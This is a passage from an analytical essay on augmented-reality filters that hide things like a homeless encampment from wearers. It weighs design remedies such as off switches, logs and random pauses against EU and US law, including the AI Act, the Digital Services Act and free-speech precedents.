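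A switch to the unfiltered view would let the commuter immediately check anything she doubts, even if she needs the glasses to see clearly. A passthrough headset already has the unedited picture, so the switch would be cheap to build. But without a mark, she has no reason to press it. An all-or-nothing switch would also force her to put up with glare and traffic noise to see the tents. Strecker and colleagues describe finer controls for online recommendations, including separate profiles and the sliders TikTok offers for choosing more or less of a topic. With similar controls, she could keep the glare filter and turn off the one that hides people.

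A log could show her each evening that the software had hidden 31 tents and 12 people. It would reveal gradual changes, such as the first day the software hid people as well as tents. But a log with pictures would be a surveillance record of homeless people who never agreed to it. A log of counts would avoid that but still expose the wearer. *Do We Need Responsible XR?* warns that devices which record behavior and bodily reactions can reveal a user's aversions, and a log of everything she has hidden comes close to a list of them. The glasses could reduce this risk by storing the log only on the device and deleting it after a month.

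Companies could also publish citywide totals, which would help researchers but might backfire. Residents who learned that most of their neighbors no longer saw the tents might decide that a council meeting was not worth attending.

### Seeing the same street at the same time

Regular pauses in filtering would reach wearers who never press a switch or open a log. Suppose the filter turns itself off on one randomly chosen walk in ten. Over 20 walks in a month, the chance that a wearer sees the tents at least once is

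1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

In the earlier example, 80% of residents pass the encampment in a month, and half of those use the filter. If they each pass it 20 times that month, these pauses would raise the share of residents who have seen it from 40% to 75%. The chance that two random residents have both seen it would rise from 16% to 56%, close to the 64% in a city without filters. People who pass only once or twice a month would benefit much less.

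Random pauses do less for common knowledge than pauses scheduled for everyone at once, because nobody knows who else has recently had one. If every filter in the city paused on the first Monday of the month, anyone who walked past the tents that day would know that the other passers-by could see them too. But scheduled pauses are easier to evade, because wearers could choose another route on those Mondays and a city that wanted to look better could move the tents the night before. Both kinds would need exceptions for people who use filters for medical reasons, and either could shock someone who is no longer used to seeing the street unfiltered.

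Wearers could also share their personalized views with companions, and Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues propose letting them choose which parts others may see. If a colleague pointed at the tents, the commuter's glasses could let her see what he saw. This would repair the failed conversation, but not if both used the same filter and saw the same bare wall. Sharing could also reveal private settings, such as a gambler's request to hide betting shops.

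Glasses from different manufacturers would have to exchange views in a compatible form. Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues think the EU's Digital Markets Act might be used to require this. For people without glasses, they point to research on signals that tell bystanders what a wearer is doing, and on large displays that show bystanders some of what the wearer sees. They also warn that people may reject sharing if it makes their own filter less useful.

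### Filters that widen the view

A filter could also show people things they would otherwise miss. Strecker and colleagues propose *engineered serendipity*, in which software suggests something outside a person's usual range, based on a goal the person has set or the system has inferred. A right-leaning reader who wants a broader perspective could see other viewpoints beside a political billboard. A bookshop filter could recommend books the wearer will probably hate, and a navigation app could choose a route through an unfamiliar part of town. ShoppingCoach, their supermarket filter, could gradually steer a shopper toward buying less meat if that were her goal.

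If the commuter had asked to learn more about her city, her glasses could leave the tents visible and add a note about how many beds are available at the nearest shelter. That would help her understand the encampment as well as notice it.

Strecker and colleagues offer these examples as ideas and do not report testing them. They want the software to suggest new perspectives without forcing them on anyone, let people return to their old view, and avoid interrupting someone who is about to miss a train. They acknowledge that a random suggestion could touch on a traumatic experience. A wider view could give neighbors more to talk about, even if none of them changed their minds.

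The larger obstacle is commercial. Strecker and colleagues write that few, if any, commercial recommendation systems include effective measures against narrow views, because attention brings in money. A company that sells calmer walks by changing what users perceive would have even less reason to add measures that disturb that calm.

They ask designers to consider whether an application creates a perceptual filter bubble, whether people are properly informed that they may be in one, and whether they can easily adjust it. The commuter's glasses would fail the second test. A more honest company could pass all three and still hide the tents from a customer who asked it to.

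### Sights that no filter may remove

Even for the exit signs and hazard warnings that Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues want everyone to see, they would allow software to translate or explain a sign that a visitor might not understand. A fuller list of protected sights might look like this:

| Sight | Reason to protect it | Edits a rule could still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Exits and hazard signs | A wearer may need them within seconds | Translating or enlarging them |
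| Vehicles, steps and obstacles | The wearer could hit them or fall | Softening colors and glare |
| People nearby | They may need help or want to speak | Fading a crowd; reducing a harasser to an outline |
| Notices of elections and public hearings | Residents have to act by the same date | Translating them; hiding one the wearer has already read |

Safety agencies could write the first two rows, since they already set standards for signs and vehicles. Notices are harder because somebody has to decide which ones matter. A city government is the obvious candidate, but it may have reasons to hide things, and with sole control of the list it could leave them off. Rosenberg imagines pedestrians who see virtual construction fences in place of a homeless encampment that a municipality wants to conceal. He compares this "reality-masking" to the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

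Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues suggest a looser arrangement in which individuals, associations, institutions or governments write descriptions of social values for filters to take into account. They cite instructions that tell Apertus, an open-source language model, to emphasize consensus-building and respect Switzerland's linguistic diversity. A neighborhood association could similarly publish settings that keep local landmarks and public notices in view. Nobody could reasonably object if wearers chose these settings, but the people who most wanted to avoid the encampment would be the least likely to choose them.

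The researchers admit that imposing such values may seem *paternalistic*, meaning that it limits people's freedom for their own good. A rule that keeps exit signs visible is partly paternalistic, but so are seat belt laws, and it also protects others who might be trapped behind a lost wearer. A rule that keeps other people visible mainly benefits those people, and the objection to it is that it makes the wearer give them some of her attention.

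How serious this objection is depends on what the rule requires. An outline would be enough to show the commuter that someone is there, and she could still ignore him, as she could without glasses. A rule that made her see every tent in full detail, to make her a better citizen, would be much harder to defend. The best rule would therefore require the glasses to show that someone is present but let the wearer soften that person's appearance.

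### The European AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the act with this year's amendments marked, shows how much a regulator would have to prove. The regulator must show that the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also show that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to do so.

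The harm may fall on someone other than the user, so harm to the people under the bridge could count. The other conditions are harder to meet. The commuter asked for calmer walks, so the company could argue that it did not deceive her, and walking past people she cannot see is hardly a decision. The ban would fit better if a developer paid to hide the tents and she then bought an apartment beside them, because she would have made a costly decision based on a false view.

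Article 5 covers filters more directly in its ban on systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer probably could not, for example, give the commuter glasses that read her pulse to learn what upsets her. Outside work and education, such systems count as high-risk and face further duties, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed many obligations on high-risk systems.

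Another new ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives December 2, 2026 as the date for the new prohibitions. Companies may not sell a system built for this purpose, or one that foreseeably allows it and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies even if nobody publishes the image, so it could cover a view that only the wearer sees. It resembles a "consent to augment" requirement limited to one narrow kind of edit.

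Article 50's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, although companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, treat augmented reality as a form of video covered by the marking duty.

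Under the guidelines, companies must mark the removal of people or objects if it alters the meaning of an image, but blurring faces and deleting backgrounds count as minor edits. A company might therefore argue that the tents are only background. The comparison with photography also works poorly for faces, since blurring a face can change how people treat that person.

Even where the duty applies, it requires a mark that other software can read, which doesn't help a person looking at a wall. The company also has to provide a way to detect the mark, but the commuter would use it only if she already suspected an edit. The Commission would accept unmarked live content if nobody records it, marking is technically infeasible, and users know that AI has generated or altered what they see. A notice at the start of each walk might be enough to inform them, even if it didn't mention tents.

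Article 50 also requires visible labels on *deep fakes*, which include altered video of places that would falsely appear authentic. The false brick wall seems to fit that definition. But the duty falls on whoever uses the system, and the act exempts purely personal use of AI, so the commuter does not have to label the wall. An employer who supplied the glasses would not have this exemption.

### Rules for platforms and sellers

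Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues treat the EU's Digital Services Act as a model for governing filters. Article 27 of the act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires only very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to offer an option that is not based on profiling. Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues mistakenly attribute both duties to Article 27.

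Neither article is likely to cover the commuter's glasses, because the act defines a platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A shared AR layer in which millions of people pinned notes to buildings could qualify, but her private view of the street would not. Extending Article 38 to glasses would not solve the problem either, because a factory setting that hid tents from everyone would use no profile and so could count as the option without profiling that the article requires.

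Consumer law may offer more protection. The European Commission notes that existing rules forbid misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. A company that sold "calmer walks" without saying that its software removes people from the user's view might break those rules. If the company disclosed this clearly and a commuter still wanted the filter, the rules would not stop the sale.

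On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace some of this law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty duties. It was not yet law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still had to take positions. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) had reported on the manipulative designs that a leaked draft would forbid.

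The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act could help a commuter whose glasses made the off switch hard to find. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds significant advances in the proposal but leaves open how well it would protect people from AI agents and personalized prices. The act concerns how businesses treat consumers, so it may not protect the residents of the encampment, who are not the company's customers.

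### Rosenberg's case against targeted influence

European law would therefore deal more easily with a company that secretly uses glasses against their wearer than with one that hides what she asked it to hide. Rosenberg's chapter concentrates on secret influence and describes AI-powered AR as a control system, like a thermostat that measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating until the room reaches a target. The glasses would measure the wearer's reactions and adjust what she sees and hears until she does what a sponsor wants.

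In one of his scenarios, a man thinking about buying a car sits in a coffeehouse. While he looks away, his glasses add a lifelike couple at the next table, who chat about the car they have just bought. They talk more about performance when he seems interested in the engine, and change the subject when his attention fades. He never speaks to them, so he does not realize that his pupils and posture are steering the conversation.

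Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI optimizes its power to persuade. He would also bar companies from storing data about users' behavior, limit emotion tracking, and require companies to tell users when they monitor emotional reactions. All promotional changes to a wearer's surroundings would have to be easy to distinguish from real things, and virtual salespeople would have to name their sponsors.

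If a developer paid to hide the tents, the rule on promotional changes would require a visible sign of the edit. The commuter's ordinary comfort filter also uses a feedback loop, but it is designed to calm her rather than persuade her, so the ban might not apply. Widening the ban to every loop that responds to a person's body would also outlaw glasses that dim a lamp when someone squints. The limit on stored data would also help, because software that deleted its record of her reactions each day could not learn over months to hide more.

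The chapter warns of unprecedented manipulation but reports no experiment measuring how much more AR influences people than ordinary advertising does. The case for labeling sponsored edits does not depend on such a measurement, because shoppers have good reason to want to know which customers in a coffeehouse are real. A ban on whole classes of adaptive software would need stronger evidence.

### Limits from American free-speech law

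American constitutional law would make some of these rules difficult to enact. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had worn a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. It reasoned partly that people who disliked the slogan could avert their eyes, and filters help people do that. A law that let filters hide billboards but not encampments would also discriminate by content, and courts usually strike down such laws.

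A company's right to edit what a wearer sees on the street is less clear. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated platforms' curation of posts according to their own standards as protected expression. But it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no such standards. Software that hides whatever raises a wearer's pulse resembles those feeds, so the wearer may have a stronger claim to protection than the company.

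Requirements to disclose edits have better prospects. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. Rosenberg's proposed labels for sponsored objects are similar to such disclosures. Requiring an outline around every hidden tent would go beyond *Zauderer*, because the filter that hides the tents is not an advertisement. A rule that vehicles must stay visible could be defended as a product safety measure. Rosenberg's proposed ban on persuasive feedback loops would restrict advertising, and a court would probably ask why labels were not enough.

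### Whether extended reality needs its own standards

*Extended reality* (XR) covers augmented, virtual and mixed reality. *Do We Need Responsible XR?* asks whether researchers should develop standards for responsible XR alongside those for responsible AI. The argument for separate standards is that the same device senses a person's reactions and changes what that person perceives. The paper cites a laboratory system that feeds brain scans to an image generator, which adjusts its pictures to induce a chosen mental state. If XR glasses altered a wearer's view of the street in this way, the wearer might not notice.

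Existing AI rules mostly treat output as content, so a mark hidden in a video file can satisfy a transparency requirement. A standard for XR could instead require that wearers be able to tell what is missing from their view as they walk. It could also cover problems that have little to do with false images. The paper raises the possibility that people would lose memory or social skills by relying on glasses, and that places could become so dependent on digital decoration that they would be unpleasant without it.

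Separate standards could also duplicate AI and consumer law without adding much protection. The paper offers no finished set of rules, and it questions whether its own field's ethics statements are lip service and whether publishing detailed scenarios of misuse shows companies how to carry them out. Any standard would have to turn general principles into tests that a product can fail, such as whether wearers can say how many people their glasses have hidden.

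### The case for waiting

Lawmakers have good reasons to wait before writing detailed rules for street filters, which hardly anyone can use yet. In 2025 Strecker and colleagues considered headsets too weak for daily use, especially outdoors. A rule based on today's prototypes could require the wrong kind of mark or favor the companies that helped write it.

Early rules could also hurt people who already have a use for the technology. *Do We Need Responsible XR?* mentions live captions, which let deaf people follow a conversation. Requiring a mark on every edit would clutter the view of someone who needs less visual noise, and a ban on filters that hide people could keep an autistic shopper out of a crowded store. The Commission's guidelines exempt some assistive tools from marking, such as customized voices for people with speech disabilities. Any rule for filters would need a similar exemption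 for sensory needs, preferably without requiring wearers to show a diagnosis to a device company.

Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues want a public discussion before personalized perception becomes so common that society reaches a tipping point. By then, customers may depend on their filters and companies may have built businesses around them. An off switch and a private log would be easy to include in the first products and harder to add later. Neither requires anyone to decide which sights to protect, so companies could adopt both while that debate continues.

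The case for waiting is weaker for video calls, where the technology already works. A call service could put a small symbol beside an edited face today without taking the filter away from anyone who needs it.
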